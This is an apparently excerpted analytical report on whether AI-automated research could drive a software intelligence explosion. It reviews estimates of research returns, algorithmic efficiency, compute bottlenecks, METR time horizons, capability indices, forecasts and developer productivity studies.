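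Cunningham and colleagues think the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is the best measured. If doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling the computing power for training, researchers can estimate this response from the known effects of larger training runs. The two doublings may have different effects, because some improvements in algorithms help large training runs more than small ones.

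The fourth quantity is generation time. Ord wants laboratories to report it separately for a model's initial training and for later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks with answers a computer can check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, recommends studying gains, time and resources together across several generations, because a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. If one round makes AI 20% better in three months and the next makes it 30% better in six, the gain per round rises, but the annual rate of improvement falls from 107% to 69%.

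## Estimates of returns to research from historical data

Economists can estimate the return to research, r, from data on past human research. On a balanced growth path, r is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. If algorithms improve 90% a year while research effort grows 60%, r is 1.5.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known estimates of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For the whole US economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment do not explain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalyzed the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Productivity grew 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got about 0.32.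 With an r of 0.32, doubling research effort eventually makes the economy 25% more productive.

Research has had much higher returns in computer chips than in the economy as a whole, though ideas got harder to find in both. Transistor counts grew 35% a year while the research behind them grew only about 7%, which puts r at about 5. In the simplest case of full automation, where f equals r, feedback would fade at the economy-wide value and explode at the value for chips, so an estimate for one field is a poor guide to another.

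### Why the division can mislead

Technology takes time to respond when research effort speeds up. Suppose the true r is 1, and technology and research effort are both growing 50% a year when effort's growth suddenly rises to 100% a year. Dividing technology's average growth rate over the next three years by effort's gives an estimate of 0.79 if λ and β are both 1, and only 0.54 if both are 0.1. AI laboratories have been hiring much faster since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so estimates from those years may be too low for this reason.

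The US data cover 67 years, but productivity and research effort rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues count the data as only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate, and they put it at about 0.25. But they could not rule out, at the usual 5% level, that research effort as Bloom and colleagues measured it had no effect on productivity, so these data alone don't establish that more researchers drove US growth.

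Estimates of r also depend on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and they could not say whose research to count. For a chess program, the relevant effort could be that of the few people who write the best programs, or of everyone working on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r.

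Measures of technology are no more reliable. In one study that Erdil and colleagues cite, estimated Chinese productivity growth was 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, but in another data set it was close to zero.

### Returns in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. Their most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated often since 2013. They count a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling a chess program's computing power adds roughly that much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later added an estimate for language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort.

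| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for true-or-false logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

All these central estimates are well above the figure for the US economy, and four of the six ranges include 1. The data are reasonable evidence that returns to research are higher in software than in general, but we can't tell from them which side of the threshold AI is on. The image-recognition data end in 2022 and the chess data in 2024, so both come from a period when people still did nearly all the research.

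The paper count for language models leaves out work from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on image recognition research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that such omissions lower their estimates of r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the AI companies.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from many of the same figures and adjusts them. It also gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers grew about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this estimate.

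Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r to account for two things the measurements leave out. First, laboratories improve a model after its main training, for instance by giving it better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. Second, new models can do things that older ones could not do at all. Each of these might double r, so their best guess rises to roughly 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, which allowed more experiments and gave researchers new easy ideas to find at each new scale. So for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

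These adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range includes very different outcomes. Suppose AI does all the research and software first doubles in a month. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into about three and a half months. An r below 1 rules out such an explosion in this model, but progress can still be fast. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software becomes about 30 times as good in ten months.

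### How fast algorithms improve

Much of the disagreement about r comes from its numerator. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability has fallen. The central estimates range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. One of the 3-fold estimates, from 2024, has a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The essay's best guess, which includes improvements made after the main training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

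The simplest method is to compare models of equal ability and measure how much less computation the later ones needed. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so a trend line may be based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4. It performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A trend line based on this pair alone would imply that efficiency rises fivefold every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

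More complex statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time, although some are clearly ahead. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated rate by a factor of up to nine.

Some of the measured progress may not come from algorithms. In distillation, a laboratory trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but only if the computation used to train the larger model is left out. The estimates also count better selection of training text as progress. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still improve its data, so these gains might continue in an AI feedback loop, but nobody knows how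 far.

As continuously compounded rates, 3-fold and 10-fold annual growth are 110% and 230% a year, so choosing the higher one roughly doubles r for the same growth in research effort. Once other corrections are applied, that is enough to move most of the estimates for language models from one side of 1 to the other.

### Gains that depend on scale

The numerator may also include gains that should be attributed to growing computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch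 from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, on which current language models are based, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

The gap narrowed when the team compared designs at different sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a low level of performance, but only about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the large models of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more in larger training runs. The improvements that work equally well at every size add only a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 9% a year.

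Suppose a laboratory trains models of one fixed design and uses about four times as much computing every year. Its algorithms seem to improve 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they do not improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The apparent 63% annual gain stops when the laboratory's computing stops growing. An estimate of r that credits this gain to researchers is therefore too high, and the feedback loop is weaker than it looks.

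Scale could also help explain why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. The 2.5-fold yearly rate is based on matching GPT-2, which now takes little computing, and the Transformer's advantage is comparatively small at that scale.

However, the evidence has a large gap between the small models in the experiments and the leading models. The largest experimental model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading models of 2023 used many thousands of times as much computing. A small error in the trend would therefore greatly change the final figure. The team did not test better training data, and its study ends before the recent growth of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that AI kept improving over a recent year in which training runs grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, laboratories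 might also look for different kinds of algorithms, and past data cannot show what they would find.

### Whether experiments hold research back

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to examine how the laboratories' mix of people and computing changed with prices.

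The key number is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a laboratory raises its computing per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plentiful AI researchers can largely make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips limits what any number of researchers can achieve. In that case, feedback could sustain an acceleration only if better algorithms made further ideas easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

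Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing differ in how they measure computing. Counting all research computing equally gives 2.58, which means that one can easily substitute for the other. Counting the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its leading AI models gives −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

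The contradiction comes from using two different prices for computing. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers, yet took a growing share of research budgets, which implies that it was replacing them. But leading models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. If that is the relevant price, the growing share probably means that hiring more researchers can't make up for having less computing.

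The answer depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. If that works for most ideas, AI researchers could learn a great deal with a fixed supply of chips, and more efficient algorithms would let them run ever more tests. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A small test can also undervalue an idea, as it would have with the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

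Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing at every company. That assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

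Even if the inputs are complements, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching the limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, where unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

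Ho and Whitfill use the Cobb–Douglas rule as a middle case. From OpenAI's growth since late 2022, they estimate that research computing grew 130% a year and staff 85%, continuously compounded, and that computing took about two thirds of the research budget. Research effort therefore grew about 115% a year. If AI multiplies the researchers while computing stays fixed, research effort grows only a third as fast as the number of researchers, so f is a third of r. The table applies their figures to different rates of algorithmic progress.

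| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research, r | Loop gain, f, with fixed computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 20-fold | 2.6 | 0.9 |

On these assumptions, algorithms would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for feedback to sustain itself without new chips. The result depends on computing's two-thirds share. If clever design reduced the need for experiments enough to lower that share to one third, the 10-fold rate would put f above 1.

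### The share of tasks and the efficiency of AI

All these estimates treat research effort as one quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace one strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) therefore divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing, and it includes doing the same task better.

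Learning new tasks and becoming more efficient each have a limited effect without the other. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to another 900. If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the laboratory can never have more than the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, because the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. Suppose instead that AI can do only half the tasks but becomes so efficient that its labour is practically free. People still have to do the other half, so under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, research effort can reach only about six times what the 100 people could manage alone.

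To sustain an acceleration, both parts must improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Tadepalli defines

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

where σ, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when research tasks can more easily replace one another. Both returns must exceed 1. As AI improves, the loop gain approaches the smaller of the two, so very fast progress on one cannot rescue slow progress on the other.

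The efficiency return is again a ratio of growth rates, with efficiency growth divided by staff growth at the leading laboratories. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to a recent one based on the falling price of running open models. The other three are older and measure training efficiency. They include the 9% a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for improvements that work at every scale. The weighted average is 92% a year, and staff grew about 86% a year, so the return is 1.07.

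No one has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The time horizon has been doubling every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software. How much work each doubling automates depends on how many research hours go into long tasks. In METR's test tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the hours still left to people. From these figures, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45.

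Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range for each input.

| Return | Central estimate | 95% range | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws, which is a firmer result. Only capability improves fast enough in 37% of draws, and only efficiency does in 7%.

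Better data on efficiency would therefore reduce uncertainty about whether a draw explodes more than any other measurement. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Almost none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth explode, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Estimates of this rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Uncertainty about capability matters less because the return to capability is usually far from 1.

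The capability figure is still somewhat doubtful because it relies on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, and real research may contain far more long work than METR's tests do. If Tadepalli includes tasks that took more than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and the capability return drops to about 1.4. If research tasks also cannot replace one another at all, the return drops to about 0.5.

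The larger omission is experiments, since the model uses computing only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli says the model cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would prevent an explosion. Giving experiments the weight that Ho and Whitfill do would cut the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.3. The 49% is best read as applying to the narrower question of whether AI could supply enough research labour if labour were what research lacked.

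### Applying past returns to a much larger workforce

Even a precise historical estimate of r would describe research by people whose numbers grew gradually. Jones wrote the equation for an economy in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas AI could multiply research effort many times over within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation would predict infinite progress in five minutes if there were infinitely many copies of Alec Radford.

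The return to research must also fall as software approaches its ceiling. Eth and Davidson see no particular reason for that ceiling to be just above human ability, but no one can tell from past growth rates how far away it is.

The estimates also do not account for researchers becoming more intelligent rather than more numerous. Greater intelligence could make the feedback stronger than r implies. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than algorithmic efficiency for the same research effort, which would make the feedback weaker.

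## Trends in AI capability and cost

Tests of finished AI models measure capability more directly than estimates of r do. They show very fast improvement, and some suggest that it sped up after 2023.

### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has each AI model attempt every task six times. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people were new to each task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than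 to an experienced employee's.

The trend depends on the start date and the tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
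| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Trends measured from later start dates show faster growth, which is consistent with a rising growth rate. But the trend from 2024 is based on few models, and the new tasks account for part of the speed-up. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

Later models allow a rough check of the three growth rates in the table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025, which at those rates would grow to 19, 37 or 93 hours a year later. In November 2026 METR published results from a new set with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent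 models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is close to the middle projection, so the data fit a single switch to faster exponential growth around 2023 or 2024 at least as well as they fit growth that keeps speeding up.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons have become very uncertain because METR ran short of hard tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At recent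 rates of progress, AI takes more than a year to go from a 5.3-hour horizon to a 66-hour one.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for errors in the human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, although plausible errors could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data cannot rule out.

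The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted put the ceiling too low. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point, which they placed in June 2025. The best models then had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling would be three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data, had already passed that. Their more general argument still holds. They also modelled capability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning, and showed that a series of such curves can look exponential until the breakthroughs stop.

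It's unclear how far the trend applies outside tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

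A lower horizon inside companies would not by itself change the doubling time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. One objection is that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach an 80% success rate overall.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, using a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. *Frontier Lag* reports that the data covered about 165 models and 1,470 results in April 2026. The score has no fixed maximum because new tests can be added as models master the old ones.

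The choice of tests seems to matter little for the overall trend. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks. The two correlate at 0.95, and the best models improved at nearly the same rate on both between March 2024 and October 2026. Both indices could still share a bias, because developers can train models to do well on popular kinds of test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Epoch AI's warning that a model specialised in one field may score low despite being very good in that field.

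dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Gaining a fixed number of points a year therefore means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The post also suggests that the index may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

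The AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, shows the clearest break in slope. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the change, which puts the new slope at about 29 points a year and implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The size of the break depends on how one draws the trend lines. When dprkay redrew the graph with a one-time jump at the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, the later slope was only 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. The AECI data support a rising growth rate with or without the jump, but they cover a few models from one company, and the error bars are wide.

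### Falling costs and FrontierMath

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. In one example, the cost of answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That rate is more than 80-fold a year, so estimates depend heavily on the choice of test and dates.

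A single average rate describes an exponential decline in cost but cannot show whether the decline is speeding up. It also combines the effects of cheaper chips, better algorithms, lower profit margins, and training small models on the output of large ones, so the cost series is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

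The same result looks very different in percentage points and in odds. The score rose by an average of less than seven percentage points a month, while the odds went from one success for every 19 failures to about 41 successes for every failure, doubling roughly every six weeks on average. Both calculations use only the first and last scores, so they can't show whether progress accelerated.

The start date also affects the apparent trend. Epoch launched the tier when models could solve almost none of it, and scores on such new tests usually follow an S-curve. The first half of that curve would show an acceleration on any hard benchmark.

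The tests behind high scores also leave out much of what people do at work. Epoch AI tried six leading models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### How fast the inputs have grown

These gains came while laboratories were spending more on almost everything. The table compares the growth of inputs with the growth of the time horizon and the fall in cost.

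| Series | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading models, 2010–2024 | 4- to 5-fold | 5–6 months |
| Total AI chips | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Staff at leading laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold | 8–12 months |
| Time horizon, 2019 onwards | 3.6-fold | 6–7 months |
| Time horizon, latest estimate | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Cost of a given score | 13-fold lower | about 3 months |

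The training figure comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures for chips and staff. The staff counts include people who do no research, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

Spending is harder to track. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, but they found no multi-year data on any laboratory's total research spending. The computing used to run AI researchers, which laboratories do not disclose, may be growing fastest of all. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, AI use per researcher roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026 and reached $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile, probably measured at public prices. Growth at that pace cannot last long,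 because a few more doublings would make this use unaffordable.

### Dividing progress between computing power and software

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and computing power both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a model to separate the effect of computing from that of better software. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute (training computing times algorithmic efficiency) and grows at a rate of

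γ × (growth of training computing + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where γ is the percentage by which 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon.

The estimate of γ, about 0.45, comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing, so differences in performance should mostly reflect computing. The relationship between computing and performance was close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models.

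Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 150% continuously compounded. Software progress is estimated at about 3.5-fold a year, or 127%. The two rates add up to 277%. Multiplying this sum by γ gives horizon growth of about 125% a year, so the horizon doubles every six and a half months. Software accounts for 46% of the combined 277%, the share that Tadepalli used to estimate capability returns.

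That split is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues calculated software progress indirectly, as the growth in the horizon that computing did not explain, so their estimate includes better data, better tools and any other improvement. The 95% interval for their estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

Computing may also account for part of the software share. Whitfill and colleagues use Jones's equation for algorithmic progress, with experimental computing as the only research input. If computing for training and experiments grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast, and growth in the horizon halves. If the model also includes human researchers and their number keeps growing, halving computing growth still reduces growth in the horizon by about 45%.

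OpenAI's own spending projections imply that computing power will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slow. Under these projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The data show some flattening, which may mean that γ falls as models grow. If it does, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

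AI has since progressed faster than either version predicted. With a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5, the leading models would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, but they reached it in 2026. This counts against the more pessimistic version, but it doesn't test the main prediction, because the slowdown in computing hasn't happened yet.

The model also assumes that extra AI researchers contribute nothing without more experiments, which rules out a self-sustaining software acceleration. Even without that assumption, a partial slowdown in computing would provide little evidence about how strong the feedback was.

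### Whether progress has outrun its inputs

The horizon's doubling time fell from 196 days to 3.6 months, so its growth rate rose about 1.8-fold. For training compute alone to explain this in Whitfill and colleagues' model, its growth would have had to rise from 4.5-fold a year to about 15-fold. No input series in the table shows a rise like that. Something besides training compute must have changed, unless the faster measured growth comes mostly from the change of tasks.

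AI feedback is an unlikely explanation for the first part of the speed-up. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, had a horizon of only 39 minutes, so models then could do only small pieces of research. A better explanation is that laboratories had begun training models to reason step by step and letting them use more computing on each answer, which gave laboratories a new way to turn computing into performance. They could also move computing to reasoning training from other kinds of training, so its share grew much faster than total computing. That share cannot keep doubling, and dprkay thinks it may already be too high to double again.

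The acceleration in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 is a better candidate for feedback. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study of time horizons, predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which leading models did in 2026. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks AI probably drove much of it, but has no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

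Hiring may have contributed. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. But hiring could explain an acceleration only if hiring itself sped up or the new staff were unusually productive.

The time horizon trend only weakly supports an acceleration of that size across the industry. If every leading laboratory had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, the doubling time should have fallen from about four months to just over two. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about 40 hours over a year takes just under three doublings, or one roughly every four months. The acceleration may be limited to Anthropic, too recent to show up, or hidden by errors in measuring long horizons.

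Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which puts f at about 0.6. Because this gain has been rising, f could be below 1 even if AI's help caused all of the acceleration in the AECI data.

### Forecasts as a check

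Recent AI progress has been faster than forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra set the median forecast at 24 hours to allow for recent faster growth continuing, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra already thought the forecast was too low, and by November the best models were at about 40 hours.

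In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

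In its 2025 pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked about a much larger change, a tripling of the pace of AI progress. METR was interested in economic models in which automated research could compress many years of progress into months. The measured accelerations are well short of threefold, at about 1.8 times for the time horizon relative to its long-run trend and 1.9 times for Anthropic's AECI scores.

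When AI progress beats a forecast, some of the forecaster's assumptions were wrong, but the error doesn't show which ones. A forecast of 20 hours could have been too low because laboratories bought more chips than expected, found a better training method or received more help from AI. The missed forecasts are also not independent evidence, because they covered the same 18 months and one unexpected advance in reasoning could have made most of them too low. Percentage scores exaggerate the errors as well. Scores can rise through the middle of the scale in a few months, so a forecast that is slightly late looks badly wrong.

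A better test would forecast progress from the inputs that laboratories used. Whitfill and colleagues published an online tool that forecasts the time horizon from any path of computing power. If horizons far exceeded the forecast year after year, and faster hiring and new training methods could not account for the gap, AI's own contribution to progress would become a much stronger explanation.

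## Experiments and laboratory reports on AI speeding up AI research

Studies of people at work can measure AI's contribution more directly than forecasts can. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

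The tools, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the slowdown is not a guide to how AI affects developers' speed today. The developers' misjudgement matters more, because much of the later evidence relies on people's estimates of their own speed-up.

### Why the trial is hard to repeat

METR (2026) reports that when it started a second trial, more developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Both problems keep the work on which AI helps most out of the trial. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 70% on the other half. The true average is 40%, but if the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure 10%.

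Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reprints METR's other reasons for redesigning the study. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Some online posts announced that the follow-up had found an 18% productivity gain, but Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR considers the data too compromised for a reliable result. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound.

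A cheaper method is to estimate time savings from records of people working with AI, so that nobody has to work without it. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent. They cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, some of which would not have been worth doing by hand, so they probably overstate how much more the staff achieved overall.

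### Agents and people on the same budget

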